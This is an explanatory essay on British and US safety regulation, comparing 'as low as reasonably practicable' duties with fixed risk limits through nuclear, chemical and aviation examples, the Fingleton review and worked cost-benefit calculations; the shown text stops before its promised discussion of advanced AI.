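# "As safe as reasonably practicable" versus fixed risk limits, and which suits advanced AI

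## Two ways to say how much safety is required

Most dangerous activities are legal only if the people who run them keep them safe enough. Lawmakers define "safe enough" in two main ways. They can require these people to take every precaution that is reasonable given its cost, or they can set a limit on the risk that must be met whatever the cost. Regulators of nuclear power stations and chemical plants have used both for decades, often together, and anyone who writes safety rules for advanced AI faces the same choice.

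British rules on work with ionising radiation show how the two approaches can lead to different verdicts. A worker may receive at most 20 millisieverts (mSv, a unit of radiation dose) a year, and a member of the public at most 1. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025), a report to the British prime minister, explains that operators must meet both limits by law. They must also keep doses as low as is reasonably practicable. Suppose a maintenance job gives a worker 15 mSv a year and a cheap shield would cut that to 5. The job complies with the limit but fails the practicability duty until the employer installs the shield. Now suppose another job gives a worker 25 mSv a year, even though the employer has bought every shield and remote tool that is worth its cost. The employer has met the practicability duty but is still breaking the law because the dose exceeds the limit.

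US rules combine dose limits with a duty to keep exposure "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). In July 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC, 2026) proposed to keep the limits but replace ALARA with what its draft rule calls a less subjective, "graded" approach. Fortune (2026) reported that plants would have to take stricter precautions as doses neared the limits. *US moves to eliminate longtime radiation safety principle for nuclear power* (Frazin, 2026) quotes a warning that doses which are low today could rise to the limits without any sanction. The 15 mSv job with the missing shield might then become lawful, provided the plant took any precautions the graded approach required for that dose.

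The duty to do what is reasonably practicable is a *feasibility-indexed requirement*, one whose strictness depends on what can be done at reasonable cost. The dutyholder (the person or organisation legally responsible for controlling the risk) meets it once no further reasonable measure remains. British statutes usually word it as reducing risk "so far as is reasonably practicable" (SFAIRP), while safety specialists say "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide for inspectors at Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), treats the two phrases as interchangeable. A *fixed limit*, or absolute limit, is a level of risk or exposure that the dutyholder may not exceed whatever the cost.

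Under either requirement, the inspector assesses *residual risk*, the risk that remains after safety measures. A fixed limit restricts how large that risk can be, whereas ALARP requires the dutyholder to remove as much of it as is reasonably practicable. Under ALARP, the same residual risk can therefore pass at one site and fail at another. HSE accepts, for instance, that bringing old plant up to modern standards may not be reasonably practicable, so an old plant can comply even if it is more dangerous than a new one that also complies.

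### What a fixed limit is not

A fixed limit can allow some risk. The British radiation rules rest on the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that harm is proportional to dose, however small the dose. Fingleton gives the slope as a 5% added risk of death per sievert, so a worker who receives the full 20 mSv allowed in a year takes on roughly a one in a thousand chance of dying from that exposure. HSE's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988) states that there is no such thing as "nil risk", since a person who gives up one activity takes on the risks of another. Under ALARP too, harm will sometimes occur even where a dutyholder has met the duty in full, and only stopping the activity would rule it out.

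A ban on a named substance or activity is another kind of rule. Since 1967 British regulations have prohibited the manufacture and use of 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen, for any purpose. A factory whose workers inhale very little of it still breaks the ban, though it would comply with an exposure limit. Britain has used both bans and limits for lead. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), the fullest official account of how the regulator decides what to require, describes a prohibition on certain lead glazes in pottery and blood-lead levels above which an employer must suspend a worker from the job.

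A fixed rule binds the dutyholder even when compliance is not reasonably practicable, but the regulator may have considered practicability when setting it. HSE defends the bans on 2-naphthylamine and lead glazes partly on the ground that, with good alternatives available, controlling the risk would take disproportionate effort. That is a judgement about practicability, but the law applies the bans without exceptions. Exposure limits can also be based on practicability. Under the chemical rules in force in 2001, HSE normally set a "maximum exposure limit" at what was reasonably practicable for the work where exposure was hardest to control. An employer who found even that too expensive still had no defence.

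### From a mine roadway to a national framework

The British practicability test comes from coal mining. A large part of the side of an underground roadway fell on a miner and killed him, and his widow sued. According to CASCAIDr's note *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), the Coal Mines Act 1911 gave mine owners an absolute duty to keep the roof and sides of such roadways secure. An owner could escape liability only by proving that avoiding the breach was not "reasonably practicable".

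In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal had to interpret "reasonably practicable". Lord Justice Asquith held that the phrase was narrower than "physically possible" and implied that the owner must weigh "the quantum of risk" against the "sacrifice", in money, time or trouble, needed to avert it. The owner discharges the burden of proof by showing "a gross disproportion between them", with the risk "insignificant in relation to the sacrifice". The test deliberately favours safety. HSE presumes that the dutyholder will adopt a measure, and a sacrifice somewhat greater than the benefit is not enough to rebut that presumption.

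Judges have not always used that wording. Fingleton notes that some early cases referred only to costs "disproportionate" to the risk, and that Lord Mance, in a more recent Supreme Court judgment, called gross disproportion "an unjustified gloss on the statutory wording". Fingleton recommends replacing the gross disproportion test with a plain test of proportionality. HSE's published guidance still applies the *Edwards* version.

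The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 turned this defence in a mining statute into the general standard for British workplaces. It followed a review by Lord Robens's committee, which concluded that adding ever more detailed rules, and more inspectors to enforce them, could not keep people safe. The Act instead placed broad duties on those who create risks, and qualified most of these duties with "so far as is reasonably practicable". HSE explains the qualifier by saying that nobody can guarantee absolute safety, so nobody could fulfil an unqualified duty.

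The *Edwards* computation does not set a maximum level of risk. The pressure to state one publicly came from nuclear power. Sir Frank Layfield, who chaired the inquiry into the proposed Sizewell B power station, recommended that HSE issue guidelines on the tolerable levels of risk to individuals and to society. His report was completed in 1986 and published in 1987. He thought that risk should be evaluated on the basis of public opinion and that people had too little information to understand how nuclear safety was regulated. HSE responded with its tolerability document in 1988 and revised it in 1992, after a public consultation and a second inquiry, at Hinkley Point.

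The document generalised something regulators were already doing. HSE explained that for radioactive materials, asbestos and lead, regulators fixed a level of personal exposure that was just tolerable, then required each employer to get as far below it as was reasonably practicable. HSE defined tolerating a risk as living with it for the sake of some benefit, in the confidence that someone is controlling it properly and will reduce it further when they can. An acceptable risk is one that people are prepared to take pretty much as it is.

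Layfield had asked separately about the risk to individuals and the risk to society, and one can be high while the other is low. *Individual risk* is the yearly chance that a given person dies from the hazard. It has to refer to the people who run the risk, because an average of one hang-gliding death per twenty million Britons is no useful measure of the danger to someone who hang-glides. For an industrial site, analysts usually calculate it for a hypothetical person, such as someone who lives within half a mile of the plant. *Societal risk* is the chance of a single event that harms many people.

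In a town of 50,000 where everyone has a one in 100,000 chance each year of dying from some hazard, about one person dies every two years if the deaths are independent. If the hazard could only kill everyone at once, the individual risk and the long-run average would be the same, but the town would most likely see no deaths from it for many generations, and any accident would kill everyone. HSE gives reasons for treating the second case as worse. A very large accident also destroys property, makes land unusable and disrupts political life, as Chernobyl did, and it raises questions of public accountability that scattered deaths do not.

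### Equity, utility and technology

By 2001 HSE was ready to extend the nuclear framework to workplace risks generally. It started with research on how health, safety and environmental regulators decide what to require. HSE reports that their criteria reduce to three "pure" ones, which regulators use alone or combine to form others.

An *equity-based* criterion assumes that everyone has an unconditional right to a certain level of protection. In practice it usually becomes a fixed limit. If the risk to someone is above the limit and no further control can bring it below, the risk is unacceptable whatever the benefits. HSE objects that decisions under such limits are often based on worst-case scenarios that bear little resemblance to reality, so regulators systematically overestimate risks, alarm the public and impose costs out of proportion to the gain. This objection is stronger when the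 risk has to be estimated than when exposure can be measured. An employer can read a worker's radiation dose off a badge and compare it with 20 mSv, but the yearly chance of a reactor accident has to be estimated, and an analyst who must show that it is below a limit will tend to fill gaps in the data with pessimistic assumptions.

A *utility-based* criterion compares the benefit of each safety measure with its cost, usually in money, and requires some balance between them. The *Edwards* test is one such criterion, with the balance deliberately skewed towards safety. HSE objects that these comparisons tend to leave out ethical considerations, such as the belief that certain hazards are morally unacceptable at any price, and that they put no upper bound on risk. Each comparison considers only what one more measure would cost and how much risk it would remove. When no further measure passes,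 the process ends without anyone having to ask whether the remaining risk is too great. HSE believes that society does regard some risks as too great, either because harm is too likely or because the consequences would be too extreme "however small the likelihood".

A *technology-based* criterion is satisfied when the dutyholder uses state-of-the-art controls, technical or organisational, whatever the circumstances. Its weakness is that the controls it requires may be out of proportion to the risk. HSE observes that, applied literally, it would require makers of wooden furniture to install the equipment that keeps medicine factories clinically clean. HSE does not list it as a fault, but this criterion, like the utility criterion, can also be met while a very large risk remains, because the best available controls may still leave one.

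### A limit on top, a practicability test below

HSE's framework combines all three. It is drawn as a triangle divided into bands, with risk rising towards the top. The vertical scale covers both individual risk and "societal concerns", which include societal risk and worries about, for example, harm to children or an unfair spread of danger.

A risk in the top band is *intolerable* (also called "unacceptable" in official texts), and an activity that carries such a risk is in principle ruled out whatever its benefits. The lower edge of this band is the *limit of tolerability*. An activity in the *tolerable* band below it may go ahead if the dutyholder has assessed the risk properly, has made it ALARP and reviews it periodically as knowledge and technology change. The bottom band, *broadly acceptable*, covers risks that people treat as trivial in daily life. Inspectors do not usually press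 for further reductions there, although the legal duty to take reasonably practicable measures still applies. HSE's guideline figures for a worker's yearly chance of death are one in a thousand at the upper boundary and one in a million at the lower.

HSE applies the equity criterion in the top band and relies mainly on utility in the middle and bottom bands. It supplements both with the technology criterion throughout, largely by expecting dutyholders to follow at least *relevant good practice*, the established controls that a regulator accepts as normally enough. Combining a limit with a practicability test supplies the ceiling that the test lacks. It also removes the main drawback of a limit alone, which is that a dutyholder just under it has no reason to do better. The 2001 chemical rules worked this way for substances with a maximum exposure limit. Exposure above the limit was unlawful,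 and below it the employer still had to keep exposure as low as was reasonably practicable.

The ceiling varies in firmness. In its nuclear document, HSE wrote that for the more serious risks an employer must meet the basic standard "at all costs", even if that put the employer out of business, and that reasonableness was considered only after the standard was met. The 2001 text is softer, allowing "exceptional reasons" for keeping an activity that falls in the top band and describing the numerical boundaries as guidelines rather than rigid benchmarks. Fingleton notes that of the safety levels the nuclear regulator derives from the framework, only the two dose limits have the force of law. The ceiling is therefore a strictly fixed limit only where legislation has made it one, and elsewhere is a very strong presumption that the regulator applies with some discretion.

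The framework remains in force, though who sets its limits is changing. In June 2025, HSE said it was reviewing its ALARP guidelines and republishing the tolerability framework, but did not intend to change the framework's principles. For nuclear power, Fingleton argued that ministers should decide where a risk becomes intolerable, because this is a judgement about what society values. He also proposed that regulators treat any risk in the broadly acceptable band as already ALARP unless there are strong reasons not to. In March 2026, the UK government agreed to define the tolerability of nuclear risk itself, with advice from an expert panel. According to Wangmo (2026), in *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*, the promised clarification of risk definitions was more than 90 days late at the end of September.

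## How to judge whether a risk is as low as reasonably practicable

The duty to do what is reasonably practicable applies to every risk, however small, so someone has to decide in each case whether a dutyholder has done enough. On British nuclear sites, that is usually the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which licenses and inspects them, although a court can make the final decision. Inspectors work from ONR's October 2025 guide, *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*. They essentially ask what more the dutyholder could do to reduce the risk, and why it should not do that.

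The dutyholder first puts in place the controls that are standard for the hazard. It then lists further measures, beginning with the safest, and weighs the money, time and trouble each would take against the risk it would remove. It may reject a measure only when that burden is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

### Relevant good practice

For a familiar hazard, following relevant good practice is usually enough to show that the risk is ALARP, without detailed analysis. Under ONR's definition, a "practice" can be a piece of equipment, a maintenance schedule, a training course or a method of analysing risk. "Good" means good enough to make the risk ALARP. Inspectors should not normally ask for best practice, which is a higher standard than the law requires. "Relevant", a word ONR calls crucial, means suited to the particular circumstances.

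Some sources of good practice carry more weight in court than others. Approved Codes of Practice, which have a special legal status, come first, followed by regulators' published guidance. Written standards from other government departments, standards bodies and industry groups come next, and well-established but unwritten industry practices come last. For nuclear safety, ONR also counts its own assessment principles and the standards of the International Atomic Energy Agency as good practice. It discourages dutyholders from combining parts of several standards when one covers the whole job.

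No statute mentions relevant good practice. A dutyholder may depart from it if the risk is still ALARP, but ONR may ask for evidence that the alternative works as well. The owner of an old plant has to compare it with modern standards, even though they did not exist when the plant was built. If a full upgrade is not reasonably practicable, the owner should look for a partial one.

### Further options, starting with the safest

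Where a risk is high or unusual, the dutyholder has to start with good practice and then search for further measures. ONR wants the search to begin with the safest option. It prefers eliminating a hazard to reducing it, and reducing it to controlling it. Switching to a hydraulic fluid that does not burn eliminates a hazard, while keeping less of a dangerous chemical on site reduces one. Among controls, ONR prefers robust engineering to written procedures, and measures that protect everyone to those that protect one person at a time.

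The result depends on where the dutyholder starts looking for safety measures. A dutyholder who starts from the existing plant and works upwards can stop at the first affordable improvement, whereas one who starts from the safest design has to explain why each option is not reasonably practicable before moving to the next safest.

The list of options should include partial measures and combinations of measures. A simple fix can sometimes reduce the risk within weeks while engineers prepare a fuller one. A measure can also create new dangers, for instance if a safety system triggers when nothing is wrong, so the dutyholder has to consider its effect on the whole site. ONR expects the dutyholder to record every option considered and the reasons for the choice.

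### Weighing cost against risk

The cost side covers what the dutyholder itself would bear, including buying and installing the measure, training people to use it, and any profit lost while the plant is shut for the work. The other side is the harm an accident would do, expressed in money and multiplied by the likelihood of the accident. If the accident could affect people off the site, the harm usually includes clean-up and wider economic damage.

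ONR holds every dutyholder to the same standard regardless of size or resources, so a firm in financial trouble cannot justify running a more dangerous plant by saying it can't afford a safety measure. However, ONR accepts that a lack of resources can sometimes count towards the "time" or "trouble" of a measure, for instance when a firm has several improvements to make and must decide which to make first.

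Costs and risks outside the dutyholder's undertaking do not count either. A company cannot refuse a measure because of what it would cost a different company that owns the neighbouring site. This keeps responsibility clear, but it means that each dutyholder must make its own risks ALARP while nobody has a duty to make the combined risk ALARP. Fingleton gives the example of a dockyard where late safety improvements could affect the safety of operations at sea.

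The law does not define how large a disproportion must be to count as "gross". At the public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station, John Locke, a former director general of HSE, suggested a factor of up to three for risks to workers. For risks to the public, he suggested about two where the risk is low and around ten where it is higher. Fingleton describes a similar sliding scale in nuclear practice, from ten at the "basic safety level" (ONR's numerical version of the limit of tolerability) to one at the boundary of the broadly acceptable band. A factor of one makes the test an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits, with no bias towards safety.

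ONR treats the test as mainly a matter of reasoned argument, and most cases need no calculation. A dutyholder can offer a cost-benefit analysis but cannot rely on it alone, use it to justify an intolerable risk, or use it to reject relevant good practice unless the alternative is at least as good.

### A worked example

Suppose a plant has a one in 10,000 chance each year of an accident that would kill the ten people who live beside it. A new safety system would halve that chance for the plant's remaining 30 years. The yearly chance would fall by one in 20,000, so over 30 years the system would prevent an average of 0.015 deaths (1/20,000 × 10 × 30).

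The next step is to put a price on preventing a death. We can use £2 million, which is close to the official British figure. Fingleton mentions in passing that £300,000 is about a sixth of the value the Treasury uses, which implies roughly £1.8 million. At £2 million, the benefit of the system is £30,000. Each of the ten neighbours runs a yearly risk of one in 10,000, which is the guideline limit of tolerability for members of the public, so the highest of Locke's factors, 10, applies. The operator must therefore buy the system if it costs up to £300,000.

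Now suppose that the system costs £1 million and that nothing else would reduce the risk. The cost is 33 times the benefit, so the operator may refuse the system without breaching its duty. The neighbours still face a one in 10,000 chance of being killed.

HSE objected that such comparisons put no upper bound on risk, and changing the numbers shows why. At another plant, the accident might be ten times as likely, with a yearly chance of one in 1,000, and the best available system might again lower that yearly chance by only one in 20,000. The benefit would still be £30,000, although the people living there would face ten times the guideline limit. An inspector would insist on a bigger factor, because ONR's policy is that the disproportion must be very high when the risk is above the limit. But whatever the factor, the operator may refuse to install the system if it costs enough. ONR accepts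 that a risk can be unacceptable even though the dutyholder has met the duty. An inspector may then consider closing the plant because the risk is intolerable, but the practicability calculation provides no grounds for closure.

The result also depends on which harms the operator includes. If the accident would also contaminate land that costs £100 million to clean up, the system prevents a further £150,000 of expected damage over the 30 years, and the total benefit rises to £180,000. With a factor of ten, the operator must now spend up to £1.8 million, so it must install the £1 million system. With a factor of two, the limit is £360,000, so the operator may still refuse to install it.

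### How the test fails

Good practice comes from experience, so there is little or none for a new hazard. ONR tells dutyholders to start from whatever practice is available and then work from first principles. That requires estimating how likely the accident is, which is hard if nothing like it has ever happened. In the example, engineers might be able to say only that the yearly chance is between one in 1,000 and one in 100,000. If the system halves that chance, whatever it is, the most the operator must spend on preventing deaths could be anywhere from £30,000 to £3 million. The £1 million system would then be compulsory if the chance is one in 1,000, but its cost would be grossly disproportionate if the chance is one in 100,000.

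ONR asks the dutyholder for sensitivity analysis, which means repeating the calculation with different assumptions. This shows how wide the range of results is but cannot narrow it. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a consultation draft, lets inspectors concentrate on the hazard instead where it is high or knowledge of the risk is uncertain. They then ask what the plant could do at its worst and what would prevent that. This is sensible, but it abandons the weighing of cost against risk that defines the test. The duty also extends only to reasonably foreseeable risks, so it does not cover a danger that nobody could reasonably have thought of.

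Operators can inflate the cost of a safety measure even when the hazard is familiar. ONR warns about this for shutdown costs in particular. Suppose a plant closes for 30 days of maintenance every year, each day costs £100,000 in lost profit, and fitting a safety system would extend one closure by two days. The safety system adds £200,000 in lost profit. An operator who attributes the whole closure to it would report £3.2 million, making a measure that should pass the test appear too expensive.

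The lifetime of the plant can distort the result in the same way. If the operator says the plant will close in five years, the benefit of the system falls from £30,000 to £5,000, and the most the operator must spend falls to £50,000. If it then keeps extending the plant's life by five years, it can make the same argument each time and never install the system. ONR will accept an argument based on a short remaining life only if the closing date is irrevocably fixed, typically no more than ten years away. In its 2026 draft, ONR tells inspectors to be wary of dutyholders who repeatedly extend a period of heightened risk.

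An analysis written to justify a decision already taken is harder to detect. The dutyholder chooses the options, estimates the costs and does the calculation. A manager who has decided against spending money can list only the £1 million system and leave out a £100,000 alarm that would cut the accident rate by a quarter. The alarm would bring a benefit of £15,000, so with a factor of ten the operator would have to buy it. Leaving it out can make the conclusion wrong even if every figure in the analysis is accurate.

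ONR makes this harder by expecting dutyholders to consider partial measures, record the options they rejected and have independent reviewers challenge the safety case (the structured argument that a plant is safe). But inspectors check only a sample of what they receive, and they can spot a missing option only if they know the plant well enough to think of it. The test therefore depends on the regulator having enough expertise to disagree with the dutyholder about engineering.

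### The complaint that good practice only goes up

All these failures let a dutyholder do too little. Fingleton, who led a government taskforce on nuclear regulation, thinks the British nuclear industry has the opposite problem and spends large sums on safety measures that achieve almost nothing.

Fingleton partly blames the way good practice develops. The designer of a new plant adds a safety feature, which then appears in the plant's safety case. Inspectors and other designers come to see the feature as good practice, so the next plant has to have it too. Each new plant can raise the standard for the next, even though the risk has not increased and nobody has asked whether the feature is worth its cost in a different design. A dutyholder is legally free to propose something else, but Fingleton found that inspectors and dutyholders often treat good practice as compulsory, and some people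 in the industry mistakenly call it "regulatory" good practice.

His main example is the Advanced Boiling Water Reactor, which Hitachi-GE submitted for assessment in Britain. Its spent fuel pool was on the operating deck, as is standard for this type of reactor, and the company argued from international experience that this was ALARP. Some ONR inspectors disagreed. They cited a 30 cm lift limit at Sizewell B as relevant good practice, although the two designs are fundamentally different. The alternatives included dual lifting systems, major changes to the building, and ramps, one of which would have needed a structure 230 metres long. Fingleton calls these grossly disproportionate and says that some would have increased the risk. ONR eventually accepted the original design, after an argument that took significant time and money.

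This is good evidence that inspectors can misjudge what is relevant, but weaker evidence that standards rise without reason, because the inspectors were borrowing from a different kind of reactor and the original design was kept. Fingleton has a better example of a ratchet in the regulator's own dose targets. The regulator lowered them in 2006 because average doses in the industry had fallen, although estimates of the risk from radiation had barely changed. Employers who had reduced doses therefore made the targets stricter for everyone.

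Some rise in the standard is part of the law's design. If a control becomes cheaper or engineers learn more about a hazard, more becomes reasonably practicable, and ONR lists new knowledge and new technology among the reasons good practice changes. The complaint is more reasonable when the standard rises for other reasons. ONR can already hold the standard steady by letting a company that builds several reactors of the same design use the last one as a template for the next, generally without reopening old arguments, as long as the overall risk is low and the company accounts for lessons learned in the meantime.

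Companies sometimes pay for safety features they consider pointless because, according to Fingleton, giving in often looks cheaper than arguing. Many dutyholders lack the staff to make a technical case, and some newcomers worry about their reputation with regulators. On the same reactor design, Hitachi-GE added expensive air filters that cut emissions by one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit. By contrast, the Atomic Weapons Establishment argued for proportionate earthquake protection at a new facility and saved about £94 million and nine months. The existing test allowed that saving, which suggests that part of the problem is how companies use the law, not the law itself.

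Caution can also build up inside the calculation. If an analyst doubles three estimates to be safe and then multiplies them together, the calculated risk is eight times too high, and so is the amount the operator has to spend. After Fingleton's review, the government endorsed principles that include a warning that cautious assumptions can accumulate in assessments of extremely unlikely events, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK reforms nuclear regulation*. Fingleton's remedy is more cost-benefit analysis. Operators often calculate the probability of an accident in detail but seldom compare it with the cost of a safety measure in the same detail, so most ALARP arguments rest on qualitative judgement.

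### What Fingleton proposed and how critics replied

Fingleton proposed a presumption that broadly acceptable risks are already ALARP. He had considered going further, with a fixed dose below which a risk would automatically qualify, but decided that the presumption was enough. The presumption would change very little for a small group of people. If the ten neighbours each faced a yearly risk of one in a million, removing that risk completely for 30 years would be worth only £600, and hardly any safety measure costs so little.

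It could matter a great deal for a large group. If an accident with the same one in a million chance would kill 10,000 people, each of them faces the same risk, but preventing it for 30 years would be worth £600,000. The presumption is therefore safe only if the band covers societal risk as well as individual risk. ONR's draft principles include a separate boundary for accidents that kill 100 people or more, at a yearly chance of one in ten million.

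His other main proposal, to replace gross disproportion with plain proportionality, would affect larger risks. If "proportionate" meant a factor of one, the most the operator in the example would have to spend on preventing deaths would fall from £300,000 to £30,000. Fingleton does not fix a factor, however. He would have regulators consider the nature and likelihood of the hazard, how many people it could harm and how badly, the cost and difficulty of the measure, any official guidance, and whether the measure might prevent "a desirable activity". The last of these would be a real change, because ONR does not believe it can currently lawfully consider national aims such as decarbonisation or "keeping the lights on".

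Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone of the University of Sussex object to the evidence behind these proposals. In Policy Brief's *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (2026), they argue that the review took the government's commitment to nuclear power as given and never compared it with alternatives, which they believe are generally cheaper and faster. They add that the review did not properly discuss rare but very severe accidents, and that its evidence for claiming that regulators overstate nuclear risks is hard to check.

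The complaint about evidence is fair. Fingleton explains that the report does not directly reference the evidence for its case studies, partly so that people would speak openly. An outsider therefore cannot test his account of the fuel-pool dispute. The lack of comparison with other energy sources matters less to whether a particular filter or ramp is worth its cost. It becomes important if regulators have to consider whether a safety measure would prevent a desirable activity, because somebody must then show that the activity is desirable.

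Defenders of the existing system answered the charge of excessive caution differently, pointing out that inspectors used ONR's lower numerical thresholds only to decide when to stop pressing for improvements, and that the thresholds were not binding. Fingleton replied that ONR called these thresholds "Basic Safety Objectives" and described them as reflecting modern standards, so people in the industry tried to meet them.

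### Where the reform stands in late 2026

The UK government accepted all 47 of Fingleton's recommendations in principle, but kept some flexibility over how to apply the ALARP test. *Building our nuclear nation* (2026) referred the proposal on broadly acceptable risks to the government's expert panel on tolerability, which was to report by June 2026. The panel was also to compare ONR's approach with those of foreign nuclear regulators and British regulators of other dangerous industries. Its remit excluded changes to the legal dose limits and to HSE's general framework.

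The government promised to define "gross disproportion" in legislation for the nuclear industry. It planned to consult by summer 2026 and settle any changes by the end of the year, provided they maintained protection for workers and the public. A large cut in the disproportion factor would be hard to reconcile with that condition unless the spending operators avoided had not been improving safety. The government also intends to legislate so that ONR can consider national security, climate and economic growth in its decisions.

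On 30 September, Wangmo reported that the Centre for British Progress had found significant progress on only 10 of the 47 recommendations. ONR published a new policy on relevant good practice the same day. In it, ONR emphasises that good practice is a regulatory concept that the law does not prescribe, and allows inspectors to draw on sources from outside the nuclear industry.

The clearest change so far is in ONR's draft principles, which replace the Basic Safety Objective with a "regulatory focus level" that inspectors should not treat as a target. Below that level, inspectors should not seek further improvements as long as the dutyholder's estimate of the risk is credible. In practice, this gives operators much of what Fingleton wanted for small risks but leaves the legal duty unchanged. The consultation closed on 18 September, and according to nuclear-news' *Nuclear industry and public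 invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026), ONR expected to publish the final version in December.

Regulators and companies have also promised to change their habits. *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (World Nuclear News, 2026) reports that in September ONR told the Chancellor it had revised its guidance on safety cases to encourage clearer and more proportionate arguments. In November, industry leaders and regulators sent the Chancellor a joint reply to an open letter asking them to deal with excessive risk aversion. *UK Races to Rewrite Nuclear Rules by 2027* (Bradstock, 2026) reports that the government still aims to complete the overhaul by the end of 2027. Until new legislation changes the test, an operator who wants to refuse a safety measure has to show gross disproportion.

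## How a fixed limit is set and checked

The practicability test sets no ceiling on risk, so the British framework adds a few numbers. It limits the yearly risk of death to one in 1,000 for workers and one in 10,000 for the public, and treats one in a million as broadly acceptable. HSE also considers the risk from a major industrial site intolerable if the chance of an accident that kills 50 or more people is above one in 5,000 a year.

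HSE based these numbers on comparisons with risks that people were already running, or that ministers had already decided to allow, rather than on a theory of how much risk is too much.

### Risks people already run

The worker limit comes from HSE's work on nuclear power. HSE meant it as the highest risk that any substantial group of workers could just tolerate for a large part of their working lives, though it allowed "fairly exceptional groups" to exceed it. The limit for the public is ten times lower because other people impose the risk on them "in the wider interest of society". HSE presents the factor of ten as a judgement and gives no calculation for it.

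For the lower boundary, HSE starts from the risk of dying from any cause, which is about one in 100 a year averaged over a lifetime. An extra risk of one in a million a year increases that by one ten-thousandth. HSE also points out that people happily use electricity, which carries a risk of about one in a million a year. But electricity also saves many lives, as HSE says, by powering lights, lifts and life support machines. This weakens the comparison, because people who accept a small risk from something so useful might object to the same risk from something that does nothing for them.

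### Canvey Island

HSE based its limit for large accidents on a specific decision about Canvey Island, on the Thames, where people lived around a group of industrial installations. Parliament discussed reports on the danger of a major accident there, and after improvements to the installations, ministers decided that the remaining risk was just tolerable. A government advisory committee later endorsed the same limit for the transport of dangerous substances.

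Ministers were deciding about plants that already existed, so the figure may reflect what those plants could achieve as much as the risk people should have to accept. HSE applies the figure directly only to major industrial installations, and warns that it may not be valid for a burst dam or a crush at a sports stadium.

Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues (2018) explain in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* that HSE guidance from 2012 extends this single figure to accidents of other sizes. The guidance uses a line on a graph of how often accidents kill at least a given number of people. Along the line, the permitted frequency falls tenfold when the number of deaths rises tenfold. The limit is therefore one in 1,000 a year for ten or more deaths and one in 50,000 for 500 or more. The boundary of the broadly acceptable band is a hundred times lower throughout,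 or one in 500,000 a year for 50 or more deaths.

The slope of the line is a moral choice. With this slope, one accident that kills 500 people counts roughly the same as ten accidents that kill 50 each. HSE has argued elsewhere that a single very large accident is worse than the same number of deaths spread across separate accidents, and a regulator who wanted the limit to reflect that would need a steeper line.

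### From a radiation dose to a risk

Radiation limits are doses in millisieverts, so comparing them with HSE's risk limits means multiplying the dose in sieverts by 5%, the linear no-threshold model's chance of fatal cancer per sievert. The British worker limit of 20 mSv gives 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001, or one in 1,000. Dividing a target risk by 0.05 converts it to a dose, so one in a million becomes 0.00002 sieverts, or 0.02 mSv.

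The table applies the same slope to US figures. These figures come from the NRC's July 2026 proposed rule and from an Associated Press report on it by McDermott (2026), *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*.

| Dose in a year | Where the figure comes from | Chance of fatal cancer from that dose |
|---|---|---|
| 50 mSv | US limit for workers | 1 in 400 |
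| 20 mSv | British limit for workers | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 mSv | British and US limit for the public | 1 in 20,000 |
| 0.25 mSv | Proposed US standard for radioactive emissions | 1 in 80,000 |
| 0.1 mSv | Current US standard for radioactive emissions; also a typical chest X-ray | 1 in 200,000 |
| 0.02 mSv | Dose equivalent to HSE's broadly acceptable risk | 1 in 1,000,000 |

The British worker limit matches HSE's limit of tolerability, and the public limit is twice as strict as HSE's one in 10,000. But the risks differ in timing, because a builder killed by a fall dies that year, while someone who receives 20 mSv has a one in 1,000 chance of dying from it eventually, perhaps decades later. The yearly risks also add up, so a worker who received the full 20 mSv every year for 40 years would have a 4% chance of dying as a result.

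An employer can check a worker's dose with a badge, but the risk at these levels is too small to measure. The NRC explains that about 20% of Americans will die of solid cancers anyway, which hides any effect of very low doses. If a million people each received 0.02 mSv, the model predicts one extra death among about 200,000 cancer deaths, which no study could detect. An inspector can therefore confirm that a worker is under the limit even though scientists disagree about the health risk at that limit.

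Some radiation injuries, such as skin damage, occur only above a certain dose. A regulator can find that threshold by experiment or observation, set the limit some way below it and be confident that nobody under the limit will suffer that injury. No one has found such a threshold for cancer, so someone has to choose how much cancer risk a limit will allow. Even an apparent threshold can turn out to be wrong. The NRC notes growing evidence that cataracts may develop at lower doses than experts thought, or may have no threshold at all.

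### One in a billion flight hours

Aviation has the best-known numerical safety target. US and European certification guidance for large aircraft calls for each "catastrophic failure condition" to have an average probability of no more than about one in a billion per flight hour. A failure condition is a state that one or more faults could cause, such as complete loss of pitch control. It is catastrophic if it would normally kill many people, usually by destroying the aircraft.

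Regulators worked the figure out from accident records. Earlier aircraft had roughly one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators decided that new designs should be no worse, which allowed one serious accident from system failures every ten million flight hours. But nobody could check that total until every system on the aircraft had been analysed. So regulators assumed, by their own account arbitrarily, that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions, and gave each an equal share of the total, which is one in a billion per flight hour.

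The target is therefore much less demanding than "one crash in a billion hours". A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, flies three million hours a year. If one failure condition is exactly at the target, it would occur in the fleet about once in 333 years. If 100 conditions are all at the target, the fleet would lose an aircraft about every three years. The target also leaves out most other causes of crashes. It sets no probability for pilot error, bad weather or sabotage, and separate rules cover the strength of the airframe.

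Engineers calculate the figure from the failure rates of components, because a billion hours is about 114,000 years and no manufacturer can confirm it by flying. The calculation depends heavily on whether those failures are independent. If an aircraft has two flight computers that each fail once in 100,000 hours, and the failures are independent, both should fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours, a tenth of the target rate. But if one failure in a hundred has a cause that disables both computers, such as the loss of a shared power supply, the chance of losing both rises to about one in ten million per hour, a hundred times the target.

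Besides setting a numerical limit, regulators require that no single failure, however unlikely, can cause a catastrophe. For software, they require a stricter development process when a fault would have worse consequences. They do not accept a failure probability for software, because software faults are design mistakes that do not occur at a steady rate.

### Comparing the wrong risks

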